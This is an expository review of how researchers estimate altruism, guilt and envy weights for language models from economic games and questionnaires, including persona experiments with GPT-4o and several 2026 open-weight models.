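Planning matters for estimating altruism because a selfish player who plans ahead can also contribute to a public good. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the language model's previous contribution. In the first of two rounds, contributing a token loses the language model 0.4 now and brings it 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player who plans ahead contributes if δ is above 0.5. A player who ignores the next round contributes only if its altruism share θa is above one third. Foresight can't explain a contribution in a one-round game, so including games of different lengths helps to separate foresight from altruism.

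### Priors and joint estimation

Abels and colleagues estimate all the parameters together using Bayesian inference. They begin with a prior distribution, which states how plausible each value is before they see the data, and multiply it by the likelihood. The result is the posterior distribution. Their prior treats every division of weight between material payoffs, equality and the environment as equally plausible, and does the same for every altruism share and for liking and disliking inequality. The priors for the decision parameters favour a player who plans ahead and makes few errors:

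| Parameter | Meaning | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Noise scale | Half-normal, scale 0.05 |
| δ | Weight on future rounds | Beta(4, 1), mean 0.8 |
| ω | Chance of considering only the current round | Beta(1, 4), mean 0.2 |
| b | Tendency to repeat the last action | Normal, centred on 0 |
| ε | Chance of a random answer | Beta(1, 4), mean 0.2 |

The utility function measures payoffs in units of 10 tokens, so a noise scale of 0.05 amounts to half a token for a player who cares only about its own payoff. Because the prior on λ is a proper distribution, the fit still works when a language model never varies its answers. The posterior then spreads over all the weights consistent with those answers.

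The researchers sample the posterior with a Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits sets of parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. They estimate the altruism share from its value at each step, ignoring the other parameters, so its interval includes the uncertainty about planning and noise. If low altruism and short-sightedness explain the contributions equally well, the walk will visit both, and the interval will be wide.

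### Comparison with restricted versions

Abels and colleagues tested the model on three open-weight language models, from the Gemma, Muse and Qwen families. For each language model, persona and game, they collected up to 1,400 plays across 500 scenarios. They fitted the parameters to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest, keeping all plays of a scenario in the same part.

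Three restricted versions of the model fixed the weights at the values described in the persona prompt. One assumed full planning and almost no noise, another estimated the noise scale, and the third estimated all the decision parameters. The full model generally predicted better than all three. Its advantage over the third version was smaller but still significant on every measure in every game. This suggests that the language models' choices departed from the personas in ways that noise and poor planning could not explain, at least as the full model represents them.

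A fourth version estimated the weights but assumed full planning and almost no noise. It also predicted less well, on all measures according to the results section and on "most" according to the discussion. This comparison is harder to interpret because the version removes lapses, discounting, one-step planning and repetition along with nearly all noise. Removing the noise could by itself account for much of the difference in likelihood. At this version's noise scale, a player who cares only about its own payoff would choose an action worth one token less than the best with odds of about exp(−1000), so a single such choice drastically lowers the likelihood.

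The comparison leaves out a version that estimates the weights and the noise scale but assumes full planning and no lapses or repetition, so we can't tell how much the additional mechanisms improve on ordinary logit estimation.

Abels and colleagues write that joint estimation "does not establish a unique split between preferences and decision-making". Better predictions show that the parameters together describe the choices well, but a different division between weights and planning might predict them equally well. They also note that inaccurate expectations about a partner could end up in the estimated preferences. Their disclosed scripts make this less likely but don't test for it. Planning errors can't fully explain the gap they found between weights from one-shot tests and behaviour in the games, because the gap persisted in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan.

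### What an estimate means when the model is wrong

If the assumed utility function or choice rule is wrong, the estimates are what Lu and colleagues call "pseudo-true values", the values that best fit the menus in the study. Different menus can then give different estimates for the same language model.

Suppose a chooser's guilt lowers its utility by 0.1 times the square of its lead in points, and its noise scale is 1. One researcher assumes guilt is linear in the lead and has the chooser pick between (5, 5) and (6, 4), and between (5, 5) and (6, 3). The fitted model matches both choice rates exactly and gives β = 0.31. Another researcher fits the same model to choices between (5, 5) and (8, 2), and between (6, 6) and (9, 5). This fit is also exact, but it gives β = 0.56.

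Neither made an estimation error. Each estimate summarises the choices in its own menus, but the smaller one would poorly predict choices in other menus. It implies that the chooser takes (5, 5) over (8, 2) 14% of the time, when the true rate is 65%. Fitting all four menus together would reveal the problem, because no single pair of β and λ values matches all four rates.

Such misfits are easier to measure with token scores, which have no sampling error. In Buchanan and Foster's study of risk, the fitted utility function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the log-odds of seven open-weight models.

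Sometimes a model's choices contradict one another, so no utility function can fit them exactly. This happened in Seror's study of moral questions. Seror estimated utility functions anyway but considers their validity limited because of the contradictions. Seror also used a method that does not assume a utility function to compare the models.

If the assumed utility function is wrong, the number of questions of each kind affects the estimates. Abels and colleagues' battery of one-shot tests contains 220 menus, including 50 from one budget task and only one from a climate donation task. They weight the likelihood so that large tests do not dominate. The choice of weighting would mainly affect the precision of the estimates if the utility function were correct, but it also changes their values if the function is wrong. Refitting without each test in turn shows how much the reported estimates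 depend on the mix of tests.

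## Estimates for language models and whether they predict behaviour

Lu and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4o (August 2024 version) allow the closest comparison with people. Lu and colleagues reused van Leeuwen and Alger's 18 games, utility function and estimation method, so the two sets of estimates differ mainly in whether people or the model made the choices.

| Parameter | GPT-4o | Human subjects |
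|---|---|---|
| Envy α | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Guilt β | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Kantian κ | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Noise λ, in points | 1.8 | 7.2 |

Guilt accounts for most of the difference. If we ignore the small Kantian term, a player with β = 0.61 who is ahead would give up at most 1.56 points for the partner to gain one, while a player with β = 0.24 would give up at most 0.32.

### What the GPT-4o weights leave out

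GPT-4o's cooperation varies little with the payoffs, which the weights do not show. In twelve of the games, a second mover responds to a partner who has just cooperated or invested. For a player who feels only guilt, cooperating is worthwhile if β exceeds the points given up divided by the lead avoided. For example, choosing 50 points each over 90 for itself and 10 for its partner requires a β above 0.5. The table groups the twelve games by this threshold, with three games in each row.

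| β needed to cooperate | Human subjects who cooperate | GPT-4o runs that cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 to 0.19 | 47% | 99% |
| 0.25 to 0.31 | 33% | 99% |
| 0.33 to 0.44 | 27% | 99% |
| 0.50 to 0.56 | 20% | 88% |

People cooperate less than half as often in the last row as in the first, while GPT-4o's rate hardly changes, which is why Lu and colleagues suspect that it follows a fixed rule. But the highest threshold in the twelve games is 0.56, and GPT-4o's fitted weight is 0.61. A chooser who weighed payoffs with β = 0.61 would also cooperate in every game, apart from noise, so the flat rates do not distinguish the two explanations. A game with a threshold above 0.61 would distinguish them. If mutual cooperation paid 30 each and exploiting the partner still paid 90 to the exploiter and 10 to the partner, the threshold would be 0.75. A chooser with β = 0.61 would then usually defect, while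 one following the fixed rule would still cooperate.

The small drop to 88% in the last row is probably not due to chance, since the three games in that row account for 18 of the about 22 runs in which GPT-4o failed to return cooperation. We would expect this pattern if the guilt weight were just above the threshold. However, these are also the only three games in which cooperating does not raise the players' combined payoff, so GPT-4o may be responding to that total. Two-person choices with linear utility cannot separate that motive from guilt.

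A reader who saw only the envy weights would also wrongly expect people to reject the most lopsided ultimatum offer more often than GPT-4o does. In that game, the proposer keeps 85 points and offers 15, and a rejection leaves both players with 10. GPT-4o rejected the offer in 46% of runs and people rejected it 19% of the time, yet GPT-4o's fitted envy weight, α, is less than a quarter of theirs. A single α has to cover every decision in which a player might fall behind, including whether to cooperate first and risk exploitation. People took that risk much less often than GPT-4o did, which raises their α.

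### Other models, other years

Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini, both from 2025, almost always played selfishly across all 18 games. Neither cooperated, invested, returned money or offered an equal split in more than 4% of runs in any game. As responders, both accepted every offer. They also predicted that about 94% of others would accept unequal offers, and under that prediction such offers would earn the most points.

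The researchers did not fit weights to these models, but the models' choices put upper limits on α and β. In one trust game, returning money would have lowered the second mover's payoff by 10 points and raised the investor's from 20 to 70. Neither model ever did so, which puts β below 0.17 if their choices contain little noise. They also accepted 15 points against 85 when rejection would have left each player with 10, which puts α below about 0.07. These limits are compatible with pure self-interest, but also with a negative β, since none of the games lets a player who is ahead give up points to lower the partner's payoff.

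Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, report an envy weight (α) of 0.454 and a guilt weight (β) of 0.542 for Gemma-7B, a small Google model from 2024. Gemma played the ultimatum game with pots of 2 to 10 units, 100 times in each configuration. They derived α from the lowest offer Gemma accepted more than half the time and β from its average offer, without fitting a choice model.

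Neither the α estimate nor the β estimate is well supported. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, but a responder with α = 0.454 would reject 1 unit even from a pot of 5. Accepting 1 unit from a pot of 10 requires an α below 0.125. The researchers did not ask Gemma to predict how responders would react, so its offers may reflect the risk of rejection. Even without that risk, offers close to half would show only that β is at least about 0.5.

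Corazzini and colleagues emphasise that Gemma's guilt estimate is higher than its envy estimate, which they describe as the reverse of the usual human pattern. The human subjects in the GPT-4o comparison also had a higher guilt estimate than envy estimate (0.24 against 0.16), so this ordering does not distinguish language models from people. Qwen, the other model Corazzini and colleagues studied, played only a gambling game, so it has no fairness estimate.

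The published fits cover GPT-4o, Gemma-7B, nine of the ten open-weight models whose dictator offers Cook and colleagues analysed, and three open-weight models from 2026 that are discussed below. None covers the leading closed models of 2026, and a newer model may not resemble its predecessor. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games against one another and against fixed strategies. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

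Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A guilt weight estimated for GPT-4o in 2024 is therefore a poor predictor of how OpenAI's current models behave.

Cooperation rates don't translate directly into weights on fairness and self-interest, because in a repeated game a selfish player may cooperate to keep the partner cooperating. This motive disappears in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

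In Affonso's example of a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 points, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. A player who is sure the partner will cooperate needs a β above 0.4 to cooperate in the final round, and a less confident player with no envy needs a higher β. Claude's choices could reflect that much guilt, although Affonso notes that Claude may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. Gemini may have defected because it expected its partner to defect too, so its β could still be above 0.4.

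### Why noise scales from different studies do not compare

GPT-4o's noise scale is 1.8 points, while Cook and colleagues' estimate for Mistral v0.3 is 0.34 of the pot. In a game with 100 points to divide, Mistral's value is 34 points, or about 19 times GPT-4o's, so its smaller reported number does not mean that it chooses more consistently. The 34-point figure is uncertain, since a noise scale of 10 points fits Mistral's offers equally well.

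The unit of λ can also change within a study. In the normalised function that Abels and colleagues use, λ is converted to tokens by multiplying it by 10 and dividing by the material weight θm. A λ of 0.05 therefore equals half a token for an agent that cares only about material payoffs (θm = 1) and 2 tokens for an agent with θm = 0.25.

In the GPT-4o study, each player is equally likely to move first or second, so every payoff enters expected utility multiplied by one half. Lu and colleagues say this factor can be dropped without loss of generality, but dropping it doubles λ, though it leaves α, β and κ unchanged.

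A researcher can avoid these problems by reporting how often a chooser with the estimated noise scale would take the larger amount in a simple choice, such as 60 points against 50 when nothing else differs. The chooser takes the larger amount more than 99% of the time when λ = 1.8, 80% of the time when λ = 7.2, and 57% of the time when λ = 34.

The comparison between GPT-4o and people is sounder, because both estimates come from the same games and the same function. But the human fit treats all subjects as one representative decision-maker, so differences between people count as noise. GPT-4o is a single model, so its lower λ does not mean it is more consistent than an individual person.

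### Dividing goods among other people

None of these fits estimates an efficiency weight γ, so the nearest evidence comes from decisions in which the model has no stake.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B to find the fairest way to divide goods among people who value them differently. Most of the problems came from an earlier experiment by Herreiner and Puppe, which provides human answers for comparison. One problem has three goods, 5 units of money and three people with these valuations:

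| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with their own number and person 2 also gets the money, everyone ends up with 45, for a total of 135. The highest possible total is 140, so perfect equality lowers the total by only 5. To reach 140, person 3 must get goods 1 and 3 and person 2 must get good 2, which leaves person 1 with at most the 5 units of money.

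In one problem, people proposed the equal division 55% of the time. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and Claude and Llama never did. In another problem, 33% of people chose the only perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers and the other models never did. Across all the problems, the models favoured divisions that were efficient or that left nobody preferring someone else's share.

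This apparently strong concern for efficiency may only reflect how hard it is to find equal divisions. The models' explanations describe handing out the goods one at a time to whoever values them highly, which rarely produces an equal division. The explanations also contain errors in comparing numbers. Even when prompted to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in only about 17% of its answers.

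When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a short list of divisions to choose from, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama picked it in less than 2% of their answers, and Gemini's most frequent choice in every problem was a division with the highest total. The evidence for a concern with efficiency is therefore much stronger for Gemini than for GPT-4o or Claude, whose preference reversed once they no longer had to work out the equal division themselves. A researcher would estimate a high γ from GPT-4o's open-ended answers but a low one from its choices from the lists.

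The prompts also asked which division was fairest, so the answers are judgements about fairness. A model choosing freely might weigh the total differently.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in a longer simulation. Each model assigned a series of 50 tasks to twelve smaller language models of varying ability. They treated tasks as work opportunities, so a recipient with more tasks counted as better off. They measured efficiency as correct answers relative to their cost, and fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient, so a fairness score of 1 means every recipient got the same number of tasks.

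| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 53.9 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.45 | 69.5 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 0.42 | 44.3 |
| Rule: random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Rule: best performers so far | 0.25 | 122.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian leaning, meaning that they sacrifice equality for a higher total. All 20 did distribute the tasks less equally than random assignment. But an allocator that put most weight on the total should achieve a high total, and no model reached 60% of the efficiency of the rule that favours the best performers. Grok 4 did worse on both fairness and efficiency than the rule that gives each task to whoever has had the fewest, so no positive weights on the two would make its allocation preferable to that rule's.

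Much of the inequality therefore seems to come from poor judgement about who would do the tasks well. The researchers found that some models that rank highly as chatbots, including GPT-5, relied on each recipient's initial ratings instead of the results. Limited memory may also have contributed, because each decision included only the three most recent turns.

The allocations also changed with the instructions. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence per decision lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45 and raised its efficiency. Threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average among the ten models that received this prompt. Neither study provides a value of γ that could be used in a two-person utility function. Estimating γ would require simple menus that state each recipient's payoff and do not require the model to predict anyone's performance.

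### Questionnaire choices against games

A fitted weight is more useful if it predicts choices in a different kind of task. Abels and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models from 2026: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They estimated each model's weights separately from a battery of one-shot questionnaire choices and from each of three games. In the control condition, the prompts contained nothing about what the model should value.

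The two methods produced very different estimates. In the questionnaire choices, all three models divided their material weight about equally between their own payoff and the partner's. In all three games, they put almost none of it on the partner's payoff. The weight on equality was close to zero in both settings. The environmental weight was high in the questionnaire choices and lower in every game.

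With no weight on equality, the guilt weight ρ and σ both equal the altruism share. For the same model, both are about 0.5 in the questionnaire choices, as they would be for someone who cares only about the total payoff, and about zero in the games, as they would be for someone selfish.

This gap is large enough to change the models' predicted behaviour. In the earlier public-goods example, a player who considers only the current round contributes if its altruism share is above one third. In such a game, the questionnaire weights predict full contributions, while the game weights predict none unless contributing now benefits the model in a later round.

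To exclude such later benefits, the researchers used the weights from the questionnaire choices to predict decisions in the final round of each game. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. The error was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more and left their partners with much less than predicted. Gemma's choices in that game differed from the predictions in the same way, but by less.

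The cause of the gap is unknown. The questionnaires mostly involve trade-offs between two outcomes, while each decision in the games involves both players' earnings, inequality and the environment. The partner in the games is also a script, and a model may give less weight to a script's earnings than to a passive recipient's. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so some of the gap may come from the wording. They propose varying the number of competing goals separately from how the prompt presents the outcomes.

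The altruism share cannot be negative, so a competitive model would also get an estimate of about zero in the games. The gap could therefore be larger than the near-zero estimates suggest.

People may show a similar gap, since Nunnari and Pozzi's average guilt weight is also lower in strategic games than in individual choices. The two averages come from different studies with different subjects, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison within one model. Still, they suggest that economists should also be cautious about using a guilt weight estimated from a questionnaire to predict how people play a game.

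### From one game to another

Weights carried over better between the games. Abels and colleagues tested this with 23 persona prompts that specify how much to value money, other people, equality and the environment. They correlated the weights fitted in one game with those fitted in another, across the personas, and compared these correlations with those for the questionnaire weights and for the priorities stated in the prompts.

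Estimates from another game generally predicted the environmental and material weights in the target game better than the questionnaires did. Both predicted the equality weight well, with the other games usually slightly better. The other games had no such advantage for altruism, which matters most for fairness. For Gemma and Qwen, altruism estimates from all the sources correlated strongly with those in the target game. Muse's altruism in the public goods game corresponded more closely to its questionnaire estimates than to its estimates from the other two games.

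These correlations also depend on the range of personas. Some prompts specify complete selfishness and others complete devotion to the partner, so a method can achieve a high correlation just by telling these extremes apart, even if its weight estimates for individual personas are wrong.

The researchers also used every parameter fitted in one game, including those for noise and planning, to predict individual choices in another game without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of a benchmark agent that acts almost perfectly on the priorities stated in the persona prompt. The transferred parameters were at least as accurate as the benchmark in most comparisons, and more accurate in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. They were modestly less accurate only for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool dilemma, and for Muse in the transfer from that dilemma to the public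 goods game.

The transferred parameters also assigned higher probabilities to the observed choices in every case, but this result is weaker than it seems because the benchmark agent has almost no noise. A single choice that differs from its prediction is enough to give it a very poor score on this measure, though not on choice accuracy.

Predictions of the overall outcomes were less consistent. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma always predicted the observed mix of payoffs, inequality and environmental effects better than the benchmark did, while parameters carried from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game always did worse than the benchmark. Abels and colleagues suggest that the collective-risk dilemma is the best source of parameters because contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a collective loss, as restraint does in the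 common-pool dilemma.

This test of choices did not include the questionnaire weights, so it shows that a model fitted in one game is useful in another, but not that it predicts choices better than those weights would. The closest evidence for that comparison is the final-round test, in which the questionnaire weights underestimated how much the language models would earn for themselves.

The three games also use the same endowment, actions and kind of scripted partner, so successful transfer between them is evidence of consistency across similar tasks. It does not show whether the same weights would predict how a model divides an inheritance or negotiates a price. The researchers also transferred the weights together with the noise and planning parameters, so the result does not show how much the weights contributed on their own.

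### What it would mean for a model to have a guilt weight

An estimate such as a guilt weight of 0.61 for GPT-4o describes the model together with a kind of task and a prompt. The results from the three 2026 models make it hard to assume that such a weight is a stable trait, because a change of task can move a model's weight on its partner from about one half to almost zero.

The low weights on the partner recurred in three games with different incentives, which would be unlikely if the estimates were only noise. Questionnaire and game results also agreed much more closely when a persona prompt stated how much to value the partner. The weight seems least stable when the model has to infer what the situation calls for.

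An accurate report of the estimate would therefore include its conditions. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o chose as if β were 0.61 when it played Lu and colleagues' three strategic games. Researchers can use choices from outside those games to test whether the weight describes anything broader.

For example, two of the giving menus described earlier could test the estimate of β = 0.61 for GPT-4o. In each, the model either keeps 90 points and leaves its partner 10, or gives up 12 of its own points to increase the partner's total. It should usually give when the partner gains 12 points (a utility of 43.8 against 41.2 for keeping) and keep the points when the partner gains only 4 (39.0 against 41.2). If GPT-4o gave in both menus, or in neither, the estimate would fail to predict its choices even in another simple division of points.

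## Testing whether selfish and competitive personas are resisted

Several models do not resist selfish instructions, so they show no resistance that a high fairness weight could explain. Abels and colleagues wrote prompts for six personas that value their own payoff and place no direct value on their partner's. One prompt includes the line "Other people's material outcomes do not affect your decision." Under these personas, the three open-weight models from 2026 that they tested had an average altruism share of 0.05 in the games.

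That result alone is weak evidence of obedience, because the same models put almost no weight on the partner's payoff in the games even without a persona. The questionnaire choices are a better test because the models' altruism share there was about one half without a persona. It averaged 0.009 under the six selfish personas and rose to 0.96 under personas that valued only the partner's payoff. However, the researchers tried only one wording of each persona.

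The personas removed environmental concern less completely. When they specified no weight on the environment, the estimated weight still averaged 0.21 in the questionnaire choices, compared with 0.03 in the games.

### Earlier tests of selfish personas

Selfish and competitive personas also made GPT-3.5 less generous. Phelps and Russell tested three 2023 versions of the model, with three wordings for each kind of persona. The selfish ones included "a cunning strategist" and the competitive ones "a ruthless equities trader". In the dictator game, GPT-3.5 gave 18% on average under neutral prompts, 5% under selfish ones and 3% under competitive ones.

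The personas had less effect in a six-round prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-3.5 cooperated 56% of the time under neutral prompts, 41% under selfish ones and 34% under competitive ones. The cooperation that remained under the selfish and competitive personas seems more likely to reflect noise or a poor grasp of the game than strategy. A selfish player might cooperate to keep a partner cooperating, and two of the four scripted partners copied GPT-3.5's previous move. But in the last of the three versions, cooperation under these personas did not depend significantly on the partner, even though one partner always defected. Cooperating with that partner earns nothing, while defecting earns 3 dollars a round.

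A model can also ignore a persona because it is bad at following instructions. Phelps and Russell recount that in Horton's early experiments, personas changed the choices of only the newer versions of GPT-3.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct falls between these cases. A selfish prompt cut its average gift in the dictator game by about half, from 46% to 22%.

Cook and colleagues report that personas had little effect on most of their models, but this is not evidence that the models resist selfishness, because the personas were demographic. They drew 60 fictional Americans from a synthetic NVIDIA data set, each with an age, occupation, home town and short character sketch. One was a 54-year-old secretary with "Southern charm". None of the published examples includes an instruction for the model to care only about its own money.

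The assigned persona explained between 1% and 6% of the variation in dictator offers in six of the seven models, and about 65% in the seventh, Gemma 3. Gemma 3 offered nothing without a persona and more with one, so the personas made it behave less selfishly.

### What GPT-4o did under a selfish persona

GPT-4o is the clearest candidate for resistance. Lu and colleagues repeated all 18 of their games with a system prompt instructing GPT-4o to act as "a purely self-interested participant". The ordinary prompt already instructed it to maximise its points, so the persona mainly restated that goal more forcefully.

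A high cooperation rate does not always mean that the model resisted the persona, because a selfish player sometimes cooperates too. The last column of the table shows what a player who cared only about its own points would do if it shared GPT-4o's average stated beliefs about others.

| Decision | Ordinary prompt | Selfish persona | Purely selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first | 97% | 66% | In 3 of 6 games |
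| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after cooperation | 98% | 100% | Never |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after defection | 2% | 34% | Never |
| Trust game: invests | 97% | 92% | Always |
| Trust game: returns money | 95% | 97% | Never |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 96% | 85% | In 5 of 6 games |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal offer | 92% | 95% | Always |

Investing, offering equal splits and accepting unequal offers are therefore mostly consistent with the persona. First moves in the prisoner's dilemma even became more sensitive to self-interest. With the persona, GPT-4o cooperated on its first move in 49% to 54% of runs in the three games where defection was more profitable given its beliefs, and in 72% to 98% of runs where cooperation was more profitable. Under the ordinary prompt, it did so in at least 94% of runs in every game.

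The evidence for resistance comes from how GPT-4o responded when its partner had already cooperated or invested. It almost always gave up points to reward the partner, and the selfish persona did not reduce this.

More strangely, GPT-4o cooperated with defectors in 34% of runs under the persona, up from 2%. A lower guilt weight cannot produce this change, because a player replying to a defection is never ahead, whichever reply it chooses. A negative envy weight α could make cooperation attractive, but it would be an odd result of an instruction to be selfish. The replies do not follow the payoffs either. GPT-4o cooperated with defectors in 63% of runs in a game where cooperating earned it 15 points less than defecting, and in 30% of runs in a game where the difference was only 5 points.

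The prompt format may have contributed. Lu and colleagues limited each answer to 20 characters, which left no room for reasoning, and included two sample answers in the prompt. In both samples for the prisoner's dilemma, the player cooperates after cooperation. In one, the player also defects first and cooperates after a defection, and both of these choices became more common under the selfish persona. GPT-4o may have copied parts of the samples when it had no room to work out the payoffs.

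Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o sometimes departed from the samples. When another persona told it to consider what would happen if the other participant acted in the same way, it rejected an ultimatum offer of 20 points against 80 in 96% of runs, although both samples for that game appear to show the responder accepting. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini received the same prompts and almost never cooperated. Still, the games need to be repeated with different samples, or with none, before GPT-4o's replies can count as firm evidence of resistance.

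### Playing an egoist in a story

The evidence from fiction covers more recent models but is less informative about fairness. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, November 2025) introduced the Moral RolePlay benchmark. Language models play 800 characters in fictional scenes, with the characters divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another language model looks for lines that don't fit the character and rates how serious each lapse is.

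The average score for fidelity to the character was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop, from flawed but good characters to egoists, ranged from 0.24 points for a DeepSeek reasoning model to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max among the models for which the researchers report it. Describing the role in the first or third person made little difference.

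The drop of 0.43 is modest. Each point of severity lowers a score by at least 0.5, so egoist characters averaged less than one additional minor lapse. Lapses also do not always make a character kinder or fairer. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression, which lowers the score.

The scenes involve no payoffs, so they provide no estimate of how a model would trade its own points against someone else's. The benchmark also describes egoists as both manipulative and self-serving. A model could write unconvincing manipulators and still keep all the money in a dictator game.

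Yi and colleagues suspect that safety tuning causes the drop, but they did not test the same models without safety tuning. Egoists make up 27.5% of the characters in the larger collection behind the benchmark, compared with 23.6% for paragons, so a shortage of egoists in fiction does not obviously explain the drop.

### Persona shortfall

The persona shortfall is the gap between the weight a persona implies and the weight estimated from the model's choices. A purely selfish persona implies a guilt weight β of zero, so if the estimate under that persona is 0.52, the shortfall is 0.52. If the estimate without the persona was 0.61, the instruction moved the estimate only 15% of the way to zero.

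This calculation works only if the persona implies a particular weight, as "purely self-interested" does and "a ruthless equities trader" does not. Abels and colleagues gave each persona a numerical target but described it to the models in words, so some of the gap between target and estimate may come from the wording.

In the structural explanation of resistance, safety tuning leaves a model with a high guilt weight, which a selfish instruction only partly lowers. If the weight stays above the threshold for a given menu, the model still prefers the fair option.

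A persona can lower β without changing the model's offer in the dictator game. Suppose β falls from 0.61 to 0.52. The best offer is still half, because both values are above the game's threshold of 0.5. But when the model is ahead, the most it would sacrifice to give its partner a point falls from 1.56 points to 1.08.

The frequency of equal splits may reveal the change, depending on how noisy the model's choices are. When the alternative is 90 points for the model and 10 for its partner, the advantage of an equal split falls from 8.8 to 1.6. With GPT-4o's estimated noise scale of 1.8 points, the model would choose the equal split in 99% of runs before the change and 71% after it. With a noise scale of 0.3 points, both rates would be above 99%.

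A menu with a threshold between the two weights would show the difference more clearly. For example, the model could keep 90 points and leave its partner 10, or keep 76 and leave 21. The threshold is 0.56, so the model would usually choose the second split at β = 0.61 and the first at β = 0.52.

One of the prisoner's dilemmas that Lu and colleagues used has almost the same threshold. Mutual cooperation gives each player 45 points, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 90 and the cooperator 10. If we ignore the small Kantian weight, a player needs a β above 0.56 to answer cooperation with cooperation. Cooperating also lowers the combined payoff by 10 points, so concern for efficiency cannot explain it.

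At β = 0.52, GPT-4o should have cooperated in fewer than half of the runs, but under the selfish persona it cooperated in all of them. This rules out a fall to 0.52 in this game. If a guilt weight produces these replies, the persona shortfall is at least about 0.56, and there is no sign that the instruction lowered the weight. The shortfall could be larger, but none of the games has a higher threshold to test this. The researchers did not publish weights fitted to the persona's choices.

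### Other explanations and what they predict

Several other processes could keep a model's choices fair under a selfish persona. The table shows how often a model would choose the second option in each of four menus under different explanations. The model's own payoff comes first in each option. The percentages assume no envy and, except in the row with more noise, a noise scale of 1.8 points.

| What happens under the persona | 90, 10 or 78, 46 | 90, 10 or 76, 21 | 90, 10 or 30, 30 | 40, 60 or 30, 90 |
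|---|---|---|---|---|
| β stays at 0.61 | 100% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| β falls to 0.52 | 100% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| β falls to 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| β stays at 0.61, five times the noise | 87% | 53% | 22% | 25% |
| Picks any equal split | No prediction | No prediction | 100% | No prediction |
| Picks the smaller gap | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Takes the partner's points as its own | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

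If the persona only adds noise, making choices less consistent, every rate moves towards one half. GPT-4o does not fit this pattern, because its rate of cooperation after cooperation rose from 98% to 100%. Noise also fails to explain the results in Abels and colleagues' study, where fixing the weights at values matching the personas gave worse predictions even when the researchers allowed noise and planning errors to vary.

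A model may follow a fixed rule of always splitting equally. It would then choose 30 points each over 90 for itself, which a model with β = 0.61 would almost never do. When no option is an equal split, the rule makes no prediction, so the choices may look erratic or follow some other motive. The model may also apply the rule only when it recognises a sharing task. This would fit the near-zero offers that Cook and colleagues observed when they disguised the dictator game as currency trading, although a different norm could also explain those offers.

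A model may try to be selfish but count the wrong player's points. In Lu and colleagues' prompts, each outcome lists player A's points before player B's. If GPT-4o moved second as B but treated A's points as its own, it would cooperate both after A cooperated (65 points for A rather than 10) and after A defected (90 rather than 25). It cooperated after defection in only 34% of runs, so this mistake could account for at most about a third of its fair replies.

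The trust game prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, is also easy to misread. Under its rules, B moves only if A chooses right, but the prompt then lists the payoffs for B's two moves when A chooses left. A researcher can detect misreadings by asking the model how many points it would receive from each option, and can then analyze only the sessions in which it answers correctly.

A selfish player may offer half because it expects the partner to reject a smaller offer, or cooperate because it expects cooperation in return. Such a player would still keep the points in all four menus, where the partner has no move. GPT-4o's stated beliefs changed little under the persona. It predicted that 66% of others would reward cooperation, compared with 67% without the persona. These beliefs help explain its first moves and offers, but not its replies.

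A model might decline to answer instead of acting selfishly. If the researcher discards these refusals, the remaining answers will look fairer than the model's behaviour as a whole. For example, if a model refuses in 40 of 100 runs and splits equally in 54 of the other 60, the published rate of equal splits would be 90%, although the model split equally in only 54% of all runs.

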